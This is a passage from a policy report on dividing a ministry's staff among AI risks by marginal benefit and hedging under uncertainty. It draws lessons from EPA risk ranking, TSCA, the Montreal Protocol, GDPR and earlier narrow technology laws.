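- For a risk with no staff, the first official would prevent no more than λ.

λ is also what one more official would be worth to the ministry as a whole.

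*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the same comparison to where an AI company should get more computing power for safety research. The company can take it from customers or from the development of stronger models, and should choose whichever source removes more risk for each unit of service customers lose. A small cut hurts customers little, but each further cut hurts them more, so in Gan's baseline, a company that makes large enough cuts to customers' service should also slow development.

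### An example with 100 officials

An invented ministry has 100 officials and three risks. On each risk, *x* officials prevent harm of

*V*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

*V* is the expected harm that an unlimited team could prevent. *k* is how quickly a team makes progress: when *k* is 0.05, the first official prevents about 5 percent of *V*, and each later one prevents about 5 percent of what remains. The marginal benefit is *Vk*e^(−*kx*). Setting it equal to λ gives

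*x* = ln(*Vk* ÷ λ) ÷ *k*

The three teams add up to 100 people when λ is about 1.23.

| | Fraud | Catastrophic misuse | Slow labor-market harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable harm, *V* | 100 | 200 | 60 |
| Rate of progress, *k* | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Marginal benefit at the start, *V* × *k* | 5 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Best number of staff | 28 | 59 | 13 |
| Harm prevented | 75 | 139 | 19 |

This split prevents 233 units of harm. Misuse is twice as large a risk as fraud, but the ministry's first four officials should all work on fraud, where they prevent more harm. The labor team should get its first official only when the ministry has about 60 people, even though the labor risk is serious.

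A risk can also need fewer people because it is easier to reduce. If *k* for misuse doubled to 0.04, the best number of staff would fall from 59 to 51, because a smaller team could achieve most of the possible reduction. Staff numbers are therefore a poor guide to what a government cares about. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, compares this with a lawyer who spends more hours on an antitrust case than on a simple divorce, without thinking that the divorce matters less.

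### Why ranking risks by size is a worse rule

A ranking by size would put misuse first, fraud second and labor-market harm third. If the ministry assigned all 100 officials to the largest risk, it would prevent 173 units of harm instead of 233.

Dividing staff in proportion to the size of each risk ignores how hard each risk is to reduce. It gives misuse 56 people, which happens to be close to the best number. If misuse were ten times harder to reduce, with a *k* of 0.002, the best number would be zero, but the proportional rule would still assign 56.

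Hammitt makes the general argument in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reducing them efficiently. In Hammitt's example, A is the largest risk, B the next and C the smallest, but an extra dollar reduces risk the most when spent on C, then A, then B. An agency that spent its first dollar on the largest risk would therefore reduce risk less than if it had spent that dollar on the smallest.

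The ranking also depends on how officials group the risks. If they split the misuse risk of 200 into biological attacks at 90, cyberattacks at 80 and everything else at 30, fraud moves to the top at 100, even though the risks themselves haven't changed. Ranking measures by the harm each prevents per official largely avoids this problem but requires more information. Hammitt accepts ranking by size as a shortcut when the largest risks also take the fewest resources to reduce.

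In a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank, health policy researcher Tammy Tengs compared several rules for dividing a fixed budget. Tengs took ten American measures for saving lives, including smoking advice for pregnant women, heart transplants and seat belts on school buses, which together cost about $210 million a year, and worked out how many years of life the same money would save if planners funded the measures in a different order.

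| What planners fund first | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most years of life | 8,357 |
| The cheapest measures | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per year of life saved | 9,325 |

The last rule was bound to do well, because Tengs judged every rule by the years of life it saved. But even the crude rules did better than actual spending, and the one based on the number of people affected came within 4 percent of the best result. A ministry that can't estimate marginal benefits may still gain from ranking measures roughly.

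### What to do when the estimate is disputed

Experts disagree far more about misuse than about fraud, for the reasons given in the comparison of documented harms with uncertain catastrophes. In the table, only the *V* for misuse changes, and it rises or falls with the probability of an attack.

| *V* for misuse | Fraud staff | Misuse staff | Labor staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 42 | 23 | 35 |
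| 100 | 35 | 41 | 24 |
| 200 | 28 | 59 | 13 |
| 400 | 21 | 77 | 2 |

As long as all three teams have staff, each doubling of *V* adds about 18 people to the misuse team. The split therefore changes more slowly than the estimates, but a tenfold disagreement is still enough to change the misuse team from the largest to one with no staff.

The top row assigns no officials to misuse, but only by a narrow margin. The first official on misuse would prevent 0.400 units of harm, while the last official on each of the other teams prevents 0.405. Moving one person to misuse would therefore add only 0.005 units of harm. In general, small departures from the best split add little harm, so it isn't worth spending weeks debating whether a team needs 28 people or 30.

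Now suppose the ministry thinks 200 and 20 are equally likely to be right. The expected value of *V* is 110, and the best split is 34 for fraud, 44 for misuse and 22 for labor. This is a *hedge*, a choice that does reasonably well under either estimate:

| Split (fraud, misuse, labor) | Harm prevented if *V* is 200 | Harm prevented if *V* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 28, 59, 13 | 233 | 109 |
| 50, 0, 50 | 138 | 138 |
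| 34, 44, 22 | 228 | 122 |

The hedge gives misuse much more than half of 59 because ignoring a large risk is the worse mistake. A ministry that wrongly trusts the low estimate loses 95 units, while one that wrongly trusts the high estimate loses 30.

Diminishing returns justify this hedge even for officials who aren't cautious, since 44 people prevent 84 percent as much misuse as 59 would. If each added official achieved as much as the one before, the best plan would be to put everyone on a single risk, even with the same doubts about its size.

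In this example, if a quick study could settle which estimate was right before the ministry divided its staff, it would be worth assigning up to about 12 of the 100 officials to that study. Real studies rarely settle such questions, but one that only narrowed the range could still be worth a few officials.

### Four rules for dividing the staff

The even-odds split uses *expected value*, which weights each estimate by its probability. A ministry whose experts can't agree on the odds could use one of three other rules.

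*Minimum shares* guarantee each risk some staff. Suppose a minister believes the low estimate but agrees to keep 20 people on misuse. The best split is then 43, 20 and 37. The guarantee adds about 3 units of harm if the low estimate is right and prevents 56 if the high estimate is right. It is therefore worthwhile if the high estimate has more than about a 5 percent chance of being right.

*Minimax regret* keeps the largest regret as small as possible, as in the earlier example of AI licenses. *Splitting by worldview* gives each camp control over a share of the budget proportional to how plausible its view is. Holden Karnofsky described a version of this in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and called it *worldview diversification*. In the example with 100 officials, each camp controls 50 and divides them in the same proportions it would use for all 100.

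| Rule | Split | Average harm prevented at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 34, 44, 22 | 175.1 | 16 |
| Minimax regret | 36, 38, 26 | 174.5 | 12 |
| Splitting by worldview | 39, 30, 31 | 171.7 | 21 |
| Low estimate with a minimum of 20 | 43, 20, 37 | 164.8 | 39 |
| Low estimate alone | 50, 0, 50 | 138.4 | 95 |

The first three rules differ by less than 4 units on average, while relying on the low estimate alone loses about 37 units. Whether the ministry hedges matters much more than which of these three rules it uses.

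Allocating by expected value can give too much weight to one extreme estimate. Minimum shares can use up most of the budget when the list of risks is long. With the 24 risks in the Delphi study, four officials for each would take 96 of the 100. Minimax regret is sensitive to far-fetched estimates, as the license example showed.

Splitting the budget by worldview can produce very different results depending on whether the camps coordinate. If the worried camp sees that the other is already funding work on fraud and labor, it will put all 50 of its people on misuse instead of about 30. Splitting this way is attractive mainly when the camps disagree about values, such as how much future generations should count, because averaging their numbers would hide that disagreement.

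Gan's study also uses minimax regret to set fixed shares of computing power for safety research before anyone knows how productive that research will be. Committing early does little harm in the cases Gan tested, unless safety research also helps build more powerful AI. A ministry faces a similar problem if its model testers publish methods that developers can use to make their systems more capable.

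It seems most practical to divide the budget by expected value but fund a minimum team for any risk that a credible minority considers grave. Officials can then calculate the regret to check that the split doesn't rely too heavily on one estimate.

### What the formula leaves out

**Minimum team sizes.** The formula assumes that even one person achieves something, but a team of 13 may be too small to collect data, analyze it and run a retraining program. If the labor team needs at least 20 people to achieve anything, the ministry should enlarge it to 20, because the best split would then prevent 232 units, compared with 228 if the team closed. If the team needs 40, the best split that keeps it prevents only 215, so the ministry should close it and pass the work to another body.

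**Measures that serve several risks.** Suppose an expert in verifying identities would prevent 0.8 units of fraud and also 0.6 units of misuse, by making it harder to order dangerous materials under a false name. Each benefit is below λ, which is 1.23 in the original example, so neither team would hire the expert on its own. The combined benefit of 1.4 is enough to justify the hire, but someone above the team leaders has to add the two together.

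Faster progress in AI could increase both misuse and job losses, so officials who raise their estimate of one because they expect faster progress should reconsider the other. The link matters if two emergencies would need the same experts in the same week, or if one makes the other worse, as when laid-off workers become easier targets for job scams. If the harms simply add up, the link doesn't change the total expected harm.

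**Fairness to people harmed now.** Under the formula, officials would drop a fraud victim's case whenever they could prevent slightly more expected harm elsewhere. The formula also gives $500 taken from a pensioner the same weight as $500 taken from a bank. A government can reasonably decide that it owes victims an answer to their complaints, and it can calculate how much prevention it would give up to provide one. If answering complaints takes 35 people, the best split under the high misuse estimate prevents 1.7 fewer units of harm out of 233, which seems a small loss.

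Nobody can estimate *V* for a risk that isn't on the list. Keeping ten officials in reserve for such surprises reduces the harm prevented by about 9.6 units in the even-odds case. If there is a 25 percent chance of a surprise, those officials would need to prevent about 39 units of harm from it to justify the reserve. The actual loss should be smaller, because they can do useful work that they can drop at a day's notice.

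### How far the comparison with investing goes

The word *portfolio* comes from investing. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed that a mix of assets can be less risky than its parts without earning less on average. Suppose two shares each return 7 percent a year on average, with a typical swing of 20 percentage points, and their movements are unrelated. An investor who puts half the money in each still expects 7 percent, but the typical swing falls to about 14 points.

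Like investors, governments should judge a new measure by what it adds to the ones they already have, hedge against their own mistakes, regularly review the balance among measures, and avoid depending on one source of protection. If the fraud, misuse and labor teams all rely on the same developer's test reports, one false report could mislead all three.

But investors spread their money to reduce swings in their returns, whereas the ministry in the example spreads its staff because each extra official on a team achieves less. A typical investor is too small to affect the return on a share, so the thousandth dollar earns as much as the first.

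Success against one AI risk also can't make up for losses from another, as a gain on one share can make up for a loss on another. Catching more fraudsters than expected does nothing for people killed in a pandemic. An investor can see prices every day and sell within minutes, but a ministry may never observe the attack its testers prevented, and it can't reassign a biologist to do a labor economist's work. For these reasons, formulas that use past returns to calculate the best mix of shares are of little use for AI risks.

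### What happened when the EPA ranked its risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried explicit ranking in the 1980s. For its 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 EPA managers and experts spent about nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and harm to welfare such as damaged buildings and poor visibility, and didn't try to combine the four rankings. Morgenstern (1987), who headed the office that published the report, describes the project in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*.

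Their rankings often differed from the agency's priorities:

| Problem | Risk, according to the experts | EPA effort | Public concern in polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Pesticides | High | Low | Medium |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High | Low | Medium |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

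The agency's effort matched public opinion better than it matched its own experts' judgment. The ranking drew attention to slow and distant harms, including global warming, that neither the public nor the agency gave much weight at the time. A government that assigns its AI staff according to complaints could easily make the same mistake.

The study had two large gaps, and Morgenstern admits both. The experts didn't ask how easily each risk could be reduced, so they had no estimate of marginal benefit. They also ranked only the risk that remained under existing controls. Industrial water pollution, for instance, may have looked minor because the EPA was already working hard on it. Such a ranking can suggest where to add people, but cutting a team because its risk looks small could bring the risk back.

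Morgenstern still thought that resources should move toward large, neglected problems, because the first efforts on a problem usually achieve the most. That is a reasonable guess when returns diminish, but it fails if even the first efforts achieve little, as they would for misuse with a *k* of 0.002.

For the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), 39 scientists and other experts reviewed the ranking. They criticized the list for comparing pollutants, sources such as oil spills, and groups of people such as workers as if these were the same kind of thing. They also found too little data to rank the problems precisely. They sorted ecological risks into high, medium and low groups without ranking them within each group.

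The reviewers also moved closer to the marginal rule by advising the EPA to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. They listed 60 possible measures against 13 problems. For severe harms that would take a very long time to reverse, they recommended acting on incomplete evidence, as a form of insurance. They especially favored measures with immediate side benefits, such as saving energy, which slows climate change and cleans the air.

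According to the EPA Journal (1991), William Reilly, then head of the EPA, used the report's release to start a national debate on whether science should set the agency's priorities. But the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the EPA had little freedom to follow a ranking because its powers came from a dozen or so environmental laws with different standards. In 1998, the GAO was still telling the agency, in *Key Management Issues Facing EPA*, to set priorities that better reflected risk. According to Driesen, Congress even barred the EPA from some spending on climate change, which the agency and its scientific advisers ranked high.

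An AI regulator could face the same obstacle if each statute gives it a separate budget. A clause that lets the regulator move, say, 20 percent of its staff between AI programs each year would probably improve allocation more than a better ranking of the risks would.

### The critics of ranking

Driesen argues that reformers often blame bad results on bad priorities, although an agency may fail because a court blocked its rule or the problem was hard. Driesen also thinks the word *priority* covers too many decisions. Officials may be deciding what to do first, what to leave undone, or how much effort each task deserves, and a ranked list helps mainly with the first of these.

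Ranking also takes time and protects nobody by itself. The 1972 Clean Water Act required the EPA to list toxic pollutants and regulate them within 90 days, but the agency listed only nine and took years to do it. The EPA also regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants in two decades, partly because it lacked data, so in 1990 Congress listed 189 itself. In some programs, Congress barred lawsuits over the order of regulation so that companies couldn't delay the first rule by challenging the schedule.

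For a ministry with a hundred officials, the most useful lesson from the EPA's history is that a rough comparison five people can finish in a month is better than a careful one that takes 20 people two years, especially when AI may change completely in the meantime.

Other critics argue that experts' values shouldn't decide which risks matter. Finkel and Golding's *Worst Things First?*, a book from a conference on the EPA's approach, documents strong political and social opposition to using risk assessment alone. Reilly's advisers partly agreed because they thought public views reflect concerns about justice that scientific estimates can miss.

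Polls that ask about one AI risk at a time may exaggerate the disagreement between experts and the public. In *Engaging with comparative risk appraisals*, 2,065 people judged 12 environmental risks. Their judgments differed from those of experts when they considered each risk separately, but their rankings were similar to the experts' when they compared all 12 together. A ministry could instead ask a citizens' panel to divide the hundred officials among all the risks.

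### Did poor priorities cost 60,000 lives a year?

Supporters of ranking often cite an estimate by Tengs and Graham that drew on a collection of 587 measures for preventing early deaths. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) found that the median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, compared with $48,000 for the median measure against injuries and $2.8 million for the median control on toxic substances. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) had already found striking differences among 57 programs.

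In 1996 Tengs and Graham examined the 185 measures with national data. These measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved about 1.23 million. Measured in lives, the gain would have been 60,200 a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. This saving is larger than the $21.4 billion spent, presumably because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more in medical bills than they cost.

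Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found serious problems with the estimate. Of the 90 environmental measures it included, 79 had never taken effect, yet Tengs and Graham apparently treated at least 59 of these as partly or fully in use. Money that wasn't being spent on these measures couldn't be redirected to save lives elsewhere. Some measures were also listed more than once, including one control on radioactive emissions that appeared five times.

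Tengs replied that, according to experts the team interviewed, companies might have adopted some controls without a legal requirement. Heinzerling finds that implausible for controls that supposedly cost millions of dollars per year of life saved. Heinzerling was not neutral, since she had opposed Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations. But the list of measures that never took effect is documented, and Tengs's answer explains little of it.

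The estimate was also a poor guide to regulation. More than half of the potential gain came from medicine, and less than 2 percent from moving resources around within the EPA. Graham nevertheless told Congress that a smarter regulatory system could save the 60,000 lives, while Tengs denied that the research was about the EPA. The estimate counted only deaths, so it left out nonfatal illness and damage to nature, which many environmental rules aim to prevent.

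The large differences in cost are still good evidence that societies buy safety inconsistently. But the 60,000 figure is not a reliable measure of how many people die as a result, and it depends on moving money that no single planner controls. If the EPA repealed a rule that cost a factory $2.8 million, the factory would keep the money rather than pass it to a hospital. A minister can, however, reassign officials' time, so a ministry should apply the allocation rule to its own staff first and treat companies' compliance costs separately.

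### Reviewing the portfolio

Morgenstern describes how the EPA usually set its budget before the ranking. It debated small increases and cuts, seldom compared one program with another, and left the much larger base of existing work unexamined. An AI ministry could avoid this by reviewing different decisions at different intervals:

| When | What officials check | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
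| Every month | Vacancies, backlogs and staff on loan | Short loans between teams |
| Every three months | Incidents, test results and new forecasts | Use of the reserve |
| Every six months | What each team would do with five more people or five fewer | The split |
| Every two years | The list of risks and the legal limits on moving staff | The whole portfolio |
| After a serious incident | Every estimate that it affects | Emergency loans at once, permanent moves after 60 days |

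An annual review of the split would be too slow for AI, because forecasts can move by more than a year within a few months. The 60-day wait after an incident is there because officials may otherwise overreact to it.

Asking team leaders what would change with five more people or five fewer is a practical way to estimate marginal benefit. Team leaders will exaggerate, so each should name a result that someone else can check at the next review. If the fraud team asked for five people to cut its average response time from ten days to four, and the average is still nine days six months later, the ministry should discount the team's next request.

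Moving staff between teams also uses up working time. If an official needs six months of retraining for a two-year posting, only 18 months of useful work remain. The official must then prevent at least a third more harm per month in the new team than in the old one for the move to be worthwhile. Smaller differences in marginal benefit don't justify moving existing staff, but they can guide where the ministry assigns new recruits.

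Several signs suggest that a portfolio is failing:

- The estimates have changed a lot, but every team has the same share of staff as two years ago.
- Teams report how many inspections they made or documents they issued, and nobody can connect these to less harm.
- The ministry starts new work every year but can't name anything it has stopped.
- Routine work has used up the reserve before any surprise arrives.
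- Three teams each claim the full benefit of the same testing program.
- A minister cuts a team because incidents are rare, without asking whether the team is the reason.

A year without incidents is little evidence that a misuse team works well, so reviewers can test the team directly, for example by planting a dangerous capability in a model and checking whether the team finds it.

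## What broad and narrow laws achieved for earlier technologies

The EPA couldn't follow its own ranking of risks because a dozen separate laws had already set its tasks. A government with time for one AI bill has to decide how much that bill should cover. Earlier laws on chemicals, the ozone layer, privacy and home recording offer some evidence of what broad and narrow laws achieve.

### Omnibus and targeted laws

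An *omnibus law* is one statute that covers many uses or risks of a technology under a common scheme. A *targeted law* deals with one risk, one use or one class of developer. Legislators also use "omnibus" for a bill that bundles separate measures so that they pass together. For example, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" of changes to existing laws in November 2025. Such a bundle can consist entirely of targeted measures.

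A law's breadth is independent of when it acts and how specific its requirements are, though people often confuse these choices. A law can act before harm, by requiring tests or permits, or afterwards, through fines and lawsuits. It can set detailed rules, such as a speed limit, or general standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A law that covers only hospital software could still require nothing more specific than "reasonable safety". When a broad law fails, the cause may be its timing or wording rather than its breadth.

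A planner can compare the cases fairly by asking the same questions about each: what the law covered, how long it took to provide protection, how much officials enforced it, what it missed, and how lawmakers changed it.

### A broad law for chemicals

In 1976 the US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which made the EPA responsible for dealing with unreasonable risks from industrial chemicals at every stage from manufacture to disposal (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). Industry and environmental groups had both opposed the bill, and the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* describes a stalemate that ended in compromises five years after debate began.

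The compromises left the EPA with wide responsibilities but weak powers. According to Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale could remain so without any safety testing. To restrict one, the EPA had to prove an "unreasonable risk", which the act didn't define, and then choose the least burdensome measure that would reduce the risk enough. It also had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could make companies supply test data, a circular requirement that GAO's *Chemical Regulation* lists among the EPA's main difficulties.

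The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the dangers were well known. It started work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered a staged ban on most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted the benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, which is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life in the prices of the time.

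Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges objected that the EPA had left many health benefits out of its figures, had not examined milder measures than a ban, and had revealed part of its method for estimating exposure only after the public hearings closed. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section before Congress changed the act in 2016. In almost four decades, it had restricted five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals.

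Rothschild, who studied the EPA's archives, disagrees with the many people who concluded that no ban could survive a cost-benefit test. The agency had enough information to justify the asbestos ban on those grounds but refused to put numbers on much of the harm. It also argued for years with the White House budget office about whether the workplace safety agency should handle asbestos instead. The EU banned nearly all remaining uses of asbestos from 2005 under a general law on dangerous chemicals, which also suggests that breadth wasn't the main obstacle.

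While the federal law remained unchanged, states passed more than 1,100 of their own laws on chemical harms. Some had effects far beyond one state. After Maine restricted bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products. Manufacturers who disliked these laws pressed for uniform federal rules, and in 2016 Congress agreed to a trade. The EPA would no longer consider costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, and federal decisions would override more state laws. Rothschild thinks Democrats conceded too much for a change that didn't address the real problem.

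The 2016 reform also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and required a formal decision on every new one. The EPA had previously made formal decisions on about 20 percent of new chemicals, so this part of its work grew roughly fivefold, but funding for the program stayed almost level for the next six years. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency defined the scope of its first ten reviews of existing chemicals on time, then missed all but one of the later deadlines for them. It typically finished fewer than 10 percent of new-chemical reviews within the 90 days the law allows. Congress had let the EPA charge companies up to a quarter of the program's cost, but the fees covered only about 13 percent of the estimated cost, and the agency considered that estimate too low.

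In 2013 GAO calculated that the EPA would need at least ten years to assess 83 priority chemicals. At that pace, assessing the 42,039 chemicals in active use in 2022 would take about 5,000 years. Most presumably don't need a full assessment, but someone has to identify those that do.

In March 2024, 45 years after it started work on the issue, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that no earlier asbestos ban under TSCA had survived an appeal. The judges did not examine the EPA's evidence, because they found in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) that none of the challengers had shown an injury that entitled them to sue. The challengers included chemical companies' associations and groups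 that wanted a stricter rule.

Two months earlier, the same court struck down an EPA rule that had banned 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court found that the EPA's risk assessment did not meet TSCA's requirement for "substantial evidence", a tougher test than most American regulations have to pass (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). Congress removed the cost test in 2016 but kept this one, so a future industry challenger that can prove an injury may still defeat a TSCA ban.

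### A narrow treaty for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with a short list of gases that destroy the ozone layer. Countries agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998, and to freeze those of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. But NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* shows that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have kept rising under these limits, and even under the stricter ones of 1990. Projections showed a long-term fall only with the 1992 changes.

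| Year | What countries added |
|---|---|
| 1990 | End the most damaging gases by 2000 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones |
| 1992 | Bring the rich countries' deadline for most of these forward to 1996, and begin limiting HCFCs, the first substitutes |
| 2007 | End nearly all HCFC production by 2020 in rich countries and 2030 in developing ones |
| 2016 | Cut HFCs, later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

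Countries could strengthen the treaty this often partly because it has two procedures for change. Adding a new gas requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. For a gas already on the list, the parties can agree on an *adjustment*, such as an earlier deadline, which binds all of them without further ratification. Richer countries also pay into a fund that helps developing countries comply. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

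Emissions of ozone-depleting gases from human activity fell by almost 80 percent between 1987 and 2022. If they had grown by 3 percent a year, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would have reached nearly ten times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s. On the current path, it should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

The short list still left some harmful emissions uncontrolled. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, greenhouse gases that the treaty didn't limit until 29 years after it began. World production and use of HFCs peaked only in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty also exempts gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that little escapes. More has escaped than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks, together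 with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Methylene chloride is missing from the list too, because it breaks down within months. Such short-lived gases now supply about 4 percent of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Since September 2026, neither the broad American statute nor the narrow treaty has restricted most uses of this solvent, though for different reasons.

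Enforcement depends on countries reporting honestly. Air measurements suggest that emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, are higher than countries report. At the November meeting, the parties asked for more analysis but couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

### One privacy law or several

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any organization that handles information about people in the EU, from hospitals to dating apps. It relies mainly on general standards, such as collecting no more data than a purpose requires, and national authorities can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and Congress has instead passed separate statutes for areas such as video rentals (1988), health records (1996) and websites for children (1998).

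The GDPR applies to personal data rather than to particular products, so officials could use it on a product its drafters had never seen. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about a month later, with clearer privacy notices and a way to keep personal data out of training.

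National authorities share the work of enforcing the GDPR. According to the European Commission's 2024 review, they were receiving more than 100,000 complaints a year and had imposed over 6,680 fines totaling about €4.2 billion. Ireland had imposed €2.8 billion of that, because a case normally goes to the country where the company has its European headquarters, and many technology companies have theirs in Dublin.

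This arrangement can be very slow. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the campaign group noyb filed complaints against Google and Facebook. France's authority could handle the Google case itself because Google's Irish office did not yet control the relevant data processing. The French authority fined Google €50 million within eight months. The Facebook case went to Ireland, where the authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €210 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint and after a dispute with other countries' authorities. Both cases arose under the same law, so the difference in speed came from who handled them and how.

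Many authorities also had too few technical staff. The browser maker Brave, which had its own complaint against Google, reported in *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists.

Economists have measured the GDPR's side effects more thoroughly than its benefits:

- **Apps.** Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and the arrival of new apps fell by half.
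- **Websites.** Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 sites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Most of this faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising.
- **Firms.** Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that EU firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and processed 15 percent less. The effect was like a 20 percent rise in the cost of data.

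One of the GDPR's aims was to reduce how much personal data is stored, so the 26 percent drop could count as a success. The lost apps are a real downside, but the study doesn't put a value on the privacy users gained, and nobody has a good measure of it.

An American law on video rental records has lasted much better than its subject would suggest. In September 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, and 13 months later Congress banned such disclosures. The ban covers video tapes "or similar audio visual materials", which has let people sue streaming services under it long after most rental shops closed. Courts have disagreed about which viewers it protects.

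Health privacy rules took far longer to take effect. Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act in 1996, but most doctors, hospitals and insurers didn't have to follow its privacy rule until April 2003. The rule still doesn't cover most health apps. When GoodRx, a drug discount service, shared information about users' medicines with Facebook and Google, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on a separate 2009 rule about breaches of health data, which it had never enforced. In 2023, GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

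The children's law applies to those under 13. Congress left the details to the FTC, so the agency was able to extend the law to photos, location data and tracking cookies in 2013 without a new statute. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million for tracking children, and YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements on children's videos. Johnson, Lin and colleagues found in *COPPAcalypse?* (2024) that children's channels then produced 13 percent less content and lost 22 percent of their views, with the remaining views concentrated on the largest channels. The GDPR had similar side effects, so narrow laws can drive out small producers as broad ones can.

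### A law that computers overtook

In the 1980s record companies feared digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of music at home. Congress considered the first bills in 1987 and passed the Audio Home Recording Act in October 1992. The act required digital recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies. Manufacturers and importers paid a royalty of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank media, and in return nobody could sue people for copying music for their own use.

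The act applied only to machines designed or marketed mainly for recording music, which left out computers. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a pocket player that took MP3 files from a computer. The record industry sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover the Rio, because a computer's hard drive isn't a "digital musical recording" as the act defines one. In 2020 another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about car stereos that copy CDs onto a hard drive.

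Winter and Bullock use the act as a warning against regulating a technology before anyone understands it, since personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. That seems only partly right, because lawmakers knew about computers and left them out on purpose, as the court in the Rio case noted. Their bigger mistake was to define the covered devices in the statute without letting any agency add others. When people's habits changed, only Congress could have updated the act, and it never did.

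### Why the cases prove less than they seem to

Legislators choose a type of law to suit the problem. The Montreal Protocol covered few gases, a few large companies made most CFCs, and substitutes became available. The inventory under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) contains more than 86,000 chemicals, with thousands of makers and uses. The Protocol might therefore have done better than TSCA even if breadth made no difference.

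Comparing the success rates of broad and narrow laws can mislead when legislators use them on problems of different difficulty. Suppose any law, broad or narrow, solves 80 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones. Legislators face ten of each, and they use narrow laws for nine of the easy problems and one of the hard ones, and broad laws for the rest. Narrow laws will then succeed (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 30) = 75 percent of the time and broad laws only 35 percent, even though breadth has no effect.

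There are also very few cases, and writers tend to pick them because they are extreme. Winter and Bullock mention the home recording law because it failed so quickly, while writers rarely discuss narrow laws that worked uneventfully. The cases also differ in more than breadth. TSCA combined broad scope with a demanding standard of proof, and the Montreal Protocol combined narrow scope with a fund and an easy way to tighten deadlines.

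People also disagree about what success means. TSCA looks almost useless if judged by the number of bans, but its reviews may have discouraged companies from developing some dangerous new chemicals, an effect nobody can count. Total GDPR fines measure enforcement rather than gains in privacy. The ozone layer is the easiest case to judge because scientists can measure chlorine in the atmosphere.

### What the cases suggest about attention

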